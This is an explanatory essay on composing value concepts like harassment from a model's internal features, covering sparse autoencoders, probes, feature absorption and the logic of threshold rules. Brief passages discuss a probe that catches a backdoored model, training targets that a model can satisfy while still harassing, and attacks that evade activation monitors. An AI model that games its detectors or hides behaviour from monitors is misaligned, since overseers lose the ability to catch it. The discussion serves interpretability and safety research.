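# Can human value concepts be built as logical combinations of a model's existing features?

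## The proposal and the terms it uses

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent information about the text they process, and researchers can read some of it. For instance, a network may have one measurable pattern that goes with threats and another that goes with quotation. Value concepts are the concepts people use to judge conduct or outcomes, such as honesty, harm, fairness and consent. A network may not represent these as single patterns. One proposal is to build them by using AND, OR, NOT and "unless" to combine properties the model already represents. Researchers could then use the resulting formula to detect a kind of behaviour, to push the model away from it, or as a target in training.

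Harassment makes a short example. Someone might specify it as:

(threat OR demeaning remark) AND directed at a person AND NOT quoted for teaching

A composed concept is a formula of this kind over a model's existing features. John Wentworth proposed an early, related idea in an Alignment Forum post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He suggested finding the AI's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, and directing its planning at that concept. He expected this to be more like "writing our intended target in the AI's internal concept-language" than looking up a single concept. Working versions now exist for detection, including *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which checks logical rules while a model generates text.

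### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, the list typically has between three and eight thousand entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

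A feature is a property that the network represents in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it more strictly as a geometric structure that predicts when a concept is present and causally affects its expression. The simplest such structure is a direction. If φ is the direction for "threat" and h(x) is the activation for a text x, then φ·h(x) measures roughly how far the activation lies along that direction, and so how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers also look for features in single neurons and in the units of sparse autoencoders.

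A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations. It turns each activation h into a much longer list z, commonly four to eight times as long, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the rebuilding step. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets how heavily. The hope is that each entry will end up matching one concept. Nobody chooses the concepts beforehand: people, or other models, look at the texts that activate a unit most strongly and write a label for it afterwards.

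A probe starts from a chosen concept. Someone who wants to find "threat" collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier to separate threatening texts from the rest using only the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for catching a model that had been deliberately set up to misbehave when it sees a trigger. To build the probe, researchers averaged the model's activations on prompts in which it answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for prompts with the answer "no". A randomly drawn triggered input scored higher along the resulting direction than a randomly drawn ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn against judging a model's safety from probe results.

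A steering vector is used to change a model's activations. A common way to build one is to take the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of an unwanted one, which gives a direction v. Adding αv to the activation h while the model generates text shifts its output towards the wanted behaviour, and α sets the size of the shift. The same direction can be used for both detection and steering, but a logical formula that detects harassment needs an additional method before it can steer a model away from it, because adding a vector is not a logical operation. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) offers one candidate, with versions of AND, OR and NOT that act on matrices.

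### From a score to a yes or a no

Logic works on true and false, and φ·h(x) is a number. A threshold closes the gap: if the score reaches some cut-off τ, the feature counts as present. In *ActivationReasoning* (2025), Helff, Härle and colleagues treat SAE features as true-or-false propositions, and where they have labelled data they choose the τ that maximises

½ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

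that is, the average of the share of real instances that pass and the share of non-instances that fail. This gives the two rates equal weight, which is not always what one wants. Someone monitoring millions of mostly harmless conversations would probably set τ higher and accept more misses.

The formulas must also be extended from single tokens to a whole passage. Rozenfeld and colleagues count a part as present if it has appeared at any token within a window, and in their experiments the window usually covers the entire conversation. This is reasonable for a scam that unfolds over many messages, but it would be a poor choice for the harassment formula, because one textbook quotation early on would stop the formula from flagging any harassment that followed.

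The operators themselves are simple. "A AND B" is true when both sides are true, "A OR B" when at least one is, and NOT turns true into false and false into true. "Unless" introduces an exception clause, a condition that cancels a rule which would otherwise apply, and in this notation "A unless B" becomes "A AND NOT B". Three invented messages show the harassment formula at work:

| Message | Threat | Demeaning remark | Directed at a person | Quoted for teaching | Result |
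|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Come back and I'll break your arm", sent to a neighbour | yes | no | yes | no | harassment |
| A rant about how all football fans are morons | no | yes | no | no | not harassment |
| A moderators' handbook that reprints the message to the neighbour | yes | no | yes | yes | not harassment |

"NOT quoted for teaching" is true whenever the quotation score is below its threshold, which also happens if the model has no usable feature for quotation. In that case, the exception fails without any visible sign, and the handbook in the bottom row sets off the alarm.

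### Why write a value as a formula

Developers usually build a harassment detector by training a classifier on a large set of examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such sets are broad and that detectors pick up whatever else the examples share, so a detector trained on hate speech will flag harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. It is then hard to tell what went wrong. With a logical formula, a reviewer can see which parts were true and at which words.

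A formula is also easy to change. If a critic points out that publishing a stranger's home address can be harassment too, and the model has a feature for disclosing private addresses, that feature can be added to the formula with an OR. Helff and colleagues note that their rules can change without retraining the language model or the SAE. Readability also matters when auditing people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models each annotator's safety judgements as a simple rule over yes-or-no concepts, partly because checking whether a concept is present is easier to interpret than a continuous similarity score.

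The proposal's most attractive promise, that a new value needs no new training data, holds only where the parts already exist. In GAVEL, each part has its own training set of 300 samples, and a new rule over existing parts requires no retraining. But the GAVEL experiments also set aside 50 example conversations for each of nine kinds of misuse to calibrate thresholds, so a new value still required a small amount of data.

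Instead of a formula over activations, a policy could be written in plain English and given to a second language model acting as judge. The English policy is just as readable and even easier to edit, and Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GPT-4 in this role did as well as their system on plainly worded violations. The case for composed concepts over activations therefore depends on activations being harder to disguise than text, as these researchers argue.

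### Concepts as definitions

The proposal resembles the classical theory of concepts, a much older view in philosophy. On this theory, a concept is a definition made of simpler concepts that give necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough to fall under the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* sets out the standard form, in which each condition is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. The usual example is "bachelor", with the conditions "unmarried" and "man".

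The harassment formula has this form, with three conditions: the text contains a threat or a demeaning remark, the target is a person, and the text is not a quotation used for teaching. A threat is not necessary, because a demeaning remark also meets the first condition, and it is not sufficient, because the other two conditions must also hold.

The classical theory is appealing partly because it makes categorisation easy to understand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). To decide whether something falls under a concept, one checks whether each of the concept's constituents applies to it. A composed detector does much the same with activations. The theory was also supposed to cover goodness and justice, as well as simpler concepts such as bachelor, but its record is poor. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund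 Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and they still haven't agreed on a replacement after dozens of papers. Fairness is unlikely to be much easier to define.

The classical theory of concept structure has three main rivals. On the prototype view, membership in a category depends on similarity to a summary of the category's typical features. On the exemplar view, it depends on similarity to remembered individual cases. On the theory view, explanatory beliefs unify a concept and determine which features matter.

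Evidence for any of these rivals counts against the proposal but doesn't settle the matter, because the classical theory is about how concepts are structured, while a composed concept only has to sort cases roughly as people would. The parts of a composed concept also need not be simple. For example, "demeaning remark" is nearly as open to dispute as "harassment", so a formula that uses it moves some of the difficulty into a feature the model learned from examples. That might be a sensible way to divide the work, or it might just hide the problem.

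### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of building values out of features often run several questions together, so that success on one looks like success on all of them.

We can test on paper whether a formula states the concept, by assuming that every part has a perfect detector. The harassment formula fails even under that assumption. A post that gives someone's home address and invites strangers to visit can be harassment without containing a threat or an insult. Two boxers who trade threats before a fight meet every condition, but few people would say that they are harassing each other. Perhaps a few more clauses would fix this, or perhaps the exceptions never run out. In his post, Wentworth leaves the question of which targets are easy to express in a model's internal terms to experiment, but guesses that "user intention" is more likely to be one of them than "human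 values".

Even a correct formula is useless if the model lacks a feature for one of its parts, such as "quoted for teaching". Helff and colleagues looked for unsafe content using the single best SAE feature for each category. The feature for misinformation about ethics, law and safety scored 50.7% in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They attributed this to the absence of a strongly aligned feature, and their best method reached only 62%. Parts can also exist in a form too vague to use. *the pointer resolution problem*, a reply to Wentworth's proposal, raises the worry that a model's counterparts to the concepts people care about could be "very fuzzy".

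The formula may not detect the concept in new cases, because thresholds that work on one collection of texts may fail on slang, on irony or in another language. AND makes detection harder because every condition has to be true. If each of the three conditions in the harassment formula is true for 95% of real harassment, and the errors are independent, the whole formula detects only about 86% of it (0.95³).

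A formula for detecting harassment could work well as a detector but badly as a training target. When it reads ordinary text, nobody is trying to evade it. But if developers train a model to keep its harassment score low, any text that stays under the thresholds earns the reward, including harassment that none of the formula's parts detects. Wentworth thought the danger was greatest for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, where aiming at a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". Human attackers can exploit the same gap in much weaker systems. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe an attack that produces the harmful behaviour without activating the parts that should reveal it. They expect this to be difficult, because a scam that depends on a threat is hard to run without the model representing a threat, but they leave the testing to future work.

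## Whether a model's features can serve as building blocks

Anyone who writes the harassment formula assumes that some part of the network represents "threat". That part should respond to every kind of threat and to little else, even at the end of a long conversation. Researchers have looked for such parts among single neurons, SAE units and directions found with probes. All three have flaws, which carry over into any formula built from them.

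### Describing neurons with logic

A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) took a neuron and searched for the logical formula over human concepts that best described when it was active. The present proposal works in the opposite direction, building a human concept out of neurons. Mu and Andreas mainly studied an image network that recognises scenes. Their concepts were 1,105 labels, such as "water", "tennis court" and "blue", which people had attached to photographs pixel by pixel.

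For each of 512 neurons they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then scored a formula by its overlap with those places:

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

IoU stands for intersection over union, and a perfect match scores 1. The search began with single labels and kept the ten best. It extended each of these with another label, using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the formulas contained ten labels. This method can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, a 2025 follow-up, puts an exhaustive search in this setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

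The average IoU was 0.059 with one label and 0.099 with up to ten, a gain of 68%, but the overlap was still under a tenth. The longer formulas did correct some misleading labels. For example, the best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but the ten-label formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Mu and Andreas also checked 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Ten of the 88 meaningful neurons had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue. Another neuron's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like nonsense because the vocabulary had no label for the vertical rails that all three have.

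So neurons can respond to logical combinations, including ones with exceptions. But nobody chose the exception "except football fields", and anyone who used that neuron to represent "sports field" would get the exception too. Another reason for caution comes from a second experiment, on a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). The best-fitting formulas mostly described shortcuts, such as a neuron that signalled a contradiction when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

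### How one concept becomes several units

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Researchers developed SAEs to untangle these directions, but the number of units they choose for an SAE affects which concepts they find.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE can replace a general unit with more specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses punctuation as its example. Suppose a small SAE has room for only one punctuation unit, which activates on both commas and question marks and reconstructs a rough average of the two. A larger SAE can have a separate unit for each. Each token still activates only one unit, so the sparsity penalty hardly changes, but the reconstruction improves. The general punctuation unit is then no longer needed and may disappear.

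In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One unit responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't regard this as much of a problem, because both units are easy to find. A formula can combine the two with an OR. But "threat" might split into dozens of units, and the person writing the formula would have to find them all.

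### Absorption: exceptions that nobody wrote

In absorption, the general unit survives and looks right, but it is silent on some of its cases because a more specific unit has taken them over. The sparsity penalty causes this, and a small calculation shows how. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, the activation for this word contains s + w. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs both units active at strength 1, and pays

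λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

Alternatively, the "short" unit can point along (s + w)/√2. It then reconstructs the same activation by itself, at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the SAE with the lower penalty, whose "starts with S" unit is off for "short".

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another, and they reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. After the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE unit for the general feature stopped responding when both were present.

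Their main example from a real model is unit 6510 in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) In a test prompt, it was active on the other S words but inactive on "short", where unit 1085 was active instead. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how well the model could still name the word's first letter. Zeroing unit 1085 reduced this ability far more than zeroing any other unit. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from unit 1085, zeroing the unit no longer had a significant effect, so the information about the letter had moved to that unit.

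Written as a formula, unit 6510 detects

starts with S AND NOT "short"

while its label would just be "starts with S". Since labels come from the texts that activate a unit most strongly, a word on which the unit is silent never affects its label. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so training a bigger SAE is not a way out.

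Spelling made a good test because nobody disputes which words begin with S. Value concepts have no agreed set of correct answers, and many of them form the hierarchies that cause absorption. Blackmail always involves a threat, for example, and fraud always involves deception. It would not be surprising if a "threat" unit failed to activate on blackmail, and the failure would be hard to notice.

The sparsity penalty can also remove the specific units and leave the general one. *HiPACE* (2026), which applies the word "absorption" to this case too, calculates when it happens in an idealised model. If k specific concepts are active together and each differs from the general one by an amount α, the switch comes at

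λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Above this value, keeping only the general direction and accepting the errors gives a lower loss. With three active concepts, the switch happens at 1.5α². The same "fruit" family could therefore lose either "fruit" or "apple", depending on a setting unrelated to what a formula needs.

### No definitive list of parts

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that these features would have to form a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

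"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find all of a model's features by moving units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a new unit improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, it carried information that the smaller SAE had lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 units for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 units, including one for the phrase "make sure". So a feature that seems to be missing from a model may only be missing from the SAE used to examine it.

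Larger SAEs have more units, but some of those units are compounds. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover these with six units, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine units, one for each combination, and represent a blue square more sparsely by activating only one. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's 49,152 units. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

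This only partly supports composed concepts. A complicated concept does break down into simpler ones, but these are associations that add up to a direction, not conditions that something has to meet, as the parts of a definition are. For example, the parts of the "rugby" unit included references to Ireland and words starting with "R", neither of which defines rugby. Together, the parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the units' directions.

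Two SAEs of the same size also learn different features. Training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed", and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in this seed. With 512 units per SAE, 91.8% had a match in the other SAE, but with 32,768 units only 54.5% did. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that do reappear carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A broad feature such as "threat" is therefore probably safer to use than a narrow one such as "quoted for teaching". In either case, the formula's author has to find the units again whenever someone retrains the SAE.

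### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups concluded that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE units do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

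On this account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually began with one idea and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This matters more for a formula than for a general picture of the network, because the formula's threshold τ determines what each part means. Lowering τ would change this neuron's meaning from the Titanic to something like travel by steamship.

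*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides firmer measurements on one model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Random text is an easy comparison, so this figure gives little idea of how well a neuron would separate threats from jokes about threats, as a harassment monitor must. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

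*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's activations. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

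The neuron has a clean output, but it responds to a mix of inputs. A detector depends on those inputs, so using this neuron to flag text about password cracking would also flag text about Bible study. In Part 2 of the same work, neurons chosen without training data generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Another question is how many neurons a concept needs. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert sub-networks to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons support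 everything the model predicts, so a single concept must need far fewer. Still, a formula over three or four neurons probably leaves out much of what a large model represents about harassment. As of late November, inneratom-ai had not tested the 90% estimate.

The neuron findings weaken the objection that networks have no readable parts of their own, but they don't provide a catalogue of those parts. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work towards breaking models down completely into interpretable components, but that is no longer its main aim. In December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explained why the team had turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems. Investigators also need explanations for misbehaviour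 that has already happened, such as attacks on real computer systems.

A composed concept needs only a few reliable features, not a complete account of the network. Lindsey's worry about reasoning that a model doesn't write down is a reason to want detectors that read its activations.

### Features that change meaning during a conversation

The discussion so far has covered whether a feature's label is accurate on ordinary text. But people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire. Even a long conversation can be a new enough situation to reverse what a feature represents.

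Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each one with both answers. From the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their summary measure is

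margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the probe ranks them the wrong way round.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers. After a few exchanges the margin was negative, and the same happened with a direction for ethics. They suspected that these probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true or ethical one. So they retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, then moved on to more natural conversations.

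The researchers gave the model two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, even with the improved probe. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

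Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, and several of their variations fit that explanation. When two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the representations shifted back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction plainly presented as a story had much less effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more prone to them. After the chakra conversation, steering along a related direction had the opposite effect from steering in an empty conversation, though this didn't happen after the conversation about consciousness.

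The researchers used few conversations and few concepts, and they don't know the mechanism. The ethics result comes only from opposite day, so it is only a guess that a feature such as "harmful" would reverse in ordinary role play. That possibility is worrying for anyone who plans to add "unless it is fiction" to a rule, because they would probably test the rule on stories, where the features hardly move, and then apply it to role play, where they might reverse.

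### What a faulty part does to a formula

The effect of a fault depends on where the part stands. If "threat" misses some cases, the harassment formula misses them too, unless the message also contains a demeaning remark. Misses in "quoted for teaching" cause false alarms instead. A part that responds too widely does the reverse in each position. The examples below are invented:

| Fault | If it affects "threat" | If it affects "quoted for teaching" |
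|---|---|---|
| Splitting, with only one of the units in the formula | Detects threats of violence but misses threats to publish private photos | Exempts textbooks but flags court transcripts used in a law course |
| Absorption by a more specific unit | Detects most threats but no bomb threats | Exempts most teaching material but flags every slide deck |
| Related meanings at a low threshold | Flags angry complaints | Exempts abuse that someone has put in quotation marks |
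| Reversal during a conversation | Flags friendly messages and misses threats | Exempts real harassment and flags the moderators' handbook |

Compound units can also be hard to reuse. If an SAE has one unit for "threat directed at a person", that unit conveniently covers two of the formula's conditions, but someone writing a rule about threats to buildings would have no separate unit for "threat" to use.

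Absorption also undermines calculations that treat errors as independent. A "threat" unit can detect 95% of all threats and still miss every bomb threat, and anyone who discovers this gap can exploit it every time.

Someone who notices a split or absorbed feature can repair it by adding the missing units with an OR. Another option is to replace the SAE unit with a probe trained on labelled threats. Chanin and colleagues found no SAE that performed as well as the probe in the first-letter experiments. However, using probes requires a labelled data set for each part.

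Using a probe does not prevent reversal, because the directions that reversed in Gemma 3 were probes. Moving the threshold doesn't help when true cases score lower than false ones. One could add examples of conversations that cause reversal to the probe's training data, but the probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite-day examples still failed on a conversation about chakras.

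## What a logical formula over features can express

Suppose every feature is perfectly accurate, so that "threat" is true of all threats and nothing else. If a fixed list of such yes-or-no features always determines whether something is harassment, then some logical formula over those features matches that value concept exactly. But the formula may be extremely long, the features may not settle every case, and people have only a limited number of examples from which to choose a formula.

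### A formula for every category

There is a simple recipe for writing the formula. List every combination of the features, mark the combinations that belong to the category, write an AND for each marked one, and join these with OR. The harassment formula has four features: threat (T), demeaning remark (D), directed at a person (P) and quoted for teaching (Q). They have 16 combinations, of which three count as harassment:

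(T AND D AND P AND NOT Q) OR (T AND NOT D AND P AND NOT Q) OR (NOT T AND D AND P AND NOT Q)

This shortens to two conjunctions, as groups of conditions joined by AND are called:

(T AND P AND NOT Q) OR (D AND P AND NOT Q)

The recipe works for any category, even one made by flipping a coin for each combination of features, so we learn very little about fairness from the fact that a formula for it exists. The recipe also assumes that the features are "sufficient to precisely define the concepts of interest", as Rivest (1987) openly does in *Learning Decision Lists*.

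### Counting signs

Suppose a developer treats a message as manipulative if it shows at least four of six signs, such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to guilt. Writing this rule as an OR of ANDs requires a separate AND for each of the 15 possible groups of four signs.

It can't use fewer. Take a message with exactly four of the signs. At least one conjunction has to be true of it. If that conjunction left out one of the four signs, it would also be true of a message with only the other three, which should not count. So it has to name all four, and every group of four needs its own conjunction. In general, "at least k of n features" needs

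C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

conjunctions. That is 210 for 6 of 10 features and 167,960 for 11 of 20. Using an AND of ORs instead doesn't help, since 11 of 20 then takes 184,756 ORs.

A threshold rule does the same job in one line. If each x is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the rule for 11 of 20 is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ ≥ 11

A threshold rule can also give some signs more weight than others.

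Nested formulas can be much shorter than flat ones because they reuse partial counts, but they are hard to read. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) converted trained weighted sums over SAE features into exact logic circuits that averaged more than 6,000 gates. If a value concept depends on how many signs are present, it makes more sense to allow threshold rules in the formula than to spell out the count in ANDs and ORs.

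### Exactly one of two

Some simple formulas have no equivalent threshold rule. Imagine that Anna and Ben do the same chore, and that it is unfair if exactly one of them gets paid. As a formula, this is

(Anna paid AND NOT Ben paid) OR (Ben paid AND NOT Anna paid)

Now try to write it as a weighted sum, with weight u for Anna's payment, weight v for Ben's and a cut-off c. The sum has to reach c in the unfair cases and stay below it in the others:

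- Nobody paid: 0 < c
- Only Anna paid: u ≥ c
- Only Ben paid: v ≥ c
- Both paid: u + v < c

Adding the two middle lines gives u + v ≥ 2c. Since c is positive, 2c is larger than c, so this contradicts the last line, and no choice of weights works.

This rule is called XOR ("exclusive or"). Its extension to more features, "an odd number are present", is called parity. A flat formula for parity over ten features needs 512 conjunctions. Podolskii and Prior point out in *Alternation Depth of Threshold Decision Lists* that a single threshold rule can't express parity, but two layers of such rules can. For Anna and Ben, one rule would check whether at least one was paid, another whether both were, and a final rule would subtract the second result from the first.

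It's hard to think of a value that depends on whether a count is odd, but questions of fairness often involve comparing two people, which can make relevant features look irrelevant. Spanioli and David choose features by how much more often each one is active in positive examples than in negative ones. Suppose Anna and Ben are each paid half the time, independently, and a case is unfair when only one of them is paid. Anna is then paid in half of the unfair cases and half of the fair ones, and so is Ben, so neither person's payment looks relevant. Spanioli and David acknowledge that ranking features individually may miss useful combinations. This isn't a problem if the model already has a feature for unequal treatment, because the formula can use that feature directly.

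### Exceptions to exceptions

Rivest introduced decision lists, which suit rules with exceptions. A decision list is a series of conditions, each with a verdict. One reads from the top and takes the verdict of the first condition that holds. The exceptions come early in the list and the general rule comes last. Here is an invented list for judging whether it is wrong to give out someone's home address:

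1. If an ambulance crew needs the address, it is acceptable.
2. If the person agreed under threat, it is wrong.
3. If the person agreed, it is acceptable.
4. Otherwise, it is wrong.

A list like this, with one feature per condition, can always become a threshold rule. Long and Servedio, in *On the Weight of Halfspaces over Hamming Balls*, use weights that double and change sign at each step up the list. For the address, the score is

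1 − 2(agreed) + 4(under threat) − 8(ambulance)

and giving out the address is wrong if the score is above zero.

| Case | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked the person | 1 | wrong |
| The person agreed | 1 − 2 = −1 | acceptable |
| The person agreed under threat | 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 | wrong |
| The same, but an ambulance crew needs the address | 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 = −5 | acceptable |

Doubling ensures that each exception outweighs everything below it. The weights could be somewhat smaller, but not much. If the verdict changes at every step, each weight has to cancel all the opposing weights further down. Ignoring signs, the smallest whole-number weights that work are the Fibonacci numbers: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. With 20 levels of exceptions, the largest weight has to be at least 6,765. A flat formula for the same list needs only 11 conjunctions, one for each verdict of "wrong".

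Large weights are a practical problem if the sum uses raw activation strengths instead of ones and zeros. With a weight of 6,765, an error of 0.01 in measuring the top feature changes the score by about 68, enough to outweigh the lower levels of the list. Long and Servedio also link large weights to small margins, which means the rule separates some cases only narrowly and is harder to learn.

Long and Servedio prove that the weights still have to grow exponentially when no more than three features are ever present together, so SAEs do not avoid this problem just by having only a few units active at a time. If the rule is allowed to be wrong on a small share of cases, the weights no longer have to grow with the number of features. But that result assumes all cases count equally, so the errors could fall on the exceptions that people care about most.

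Letting the sum include conjunctions as well as single features, even conjunctions of just two features, also greatly reduces the weights needed. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Proskurin, 2022) shows that with conjunctions of up to d features, the hardest lists of length n need a total weight of 2 to the power n/d², up to a constant factor in the exponent, as long as d is small compared with n.

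Even twenty exceptions can each have a weight of −1 if they all make an act acceptable. The weights grow when exceptions have exceptions of their own. Podolskii and Prior measure this with "alternation depth", the number of blocks of consecutive conditions that share a verdict. The address list has a depth of three, not counting the final "otherwise", which is not a condition. A rule like that can use small weights.

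The conditions in a decision list can also be conjunctions. Rivest proved that lists whose conditions combine at most k features can express every OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most k features, as well as some formulas that such ORs can't. His proof contained a false claim, which *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) corrected by proving a stronger theorem. A condition can also be a threshold rule, so a single list could count signs of manipulation but make an exception for a game that everyone agreed to play.

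### Choosing a rule from examples

So far the rule has been known and the task was to write it down. For most values, people have judgements about particular cases and have to find a rule that fits them. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a rule gives each of them a yes or a no, so the number of possible rules is

2^(2ⁿ)

Five features have 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion possible rules. Six features have about 18 billion billion.

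A labelled example settles the answer for only one combination. Suppose someone has labelled 20 of the 32 combinations of five features. Then 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit all the labels. For any unlabelled combination, half of these rules give yes and half give no, so the examples alone provide no reason to prefer either answer.

For the same reason, a perfect fit to the examples proves little. As long as no two examples conflict, a formula with a separate conjunction for each positive example can always fit them all. Rivest makes a similar point about decision lists as long as the data, and warns that answers that aren't short may predict new cases poorly.

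The way out is to consider only some of the rules. Rivest uses a result for a family of N rules that includes the correct one. Someone draws m examples at random and picks any rule in the family that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, this rule will be wrong on at most a share ε of new cases from the same source, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

For 20 features, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 95%, the bound is about 14.5 million examples if every possible rule is allowed, although there are only about a million combinations to label. For decision lists with one feature per condition, about 3,200 examples are enough, using Rivest's estimate of how many such lists there are.

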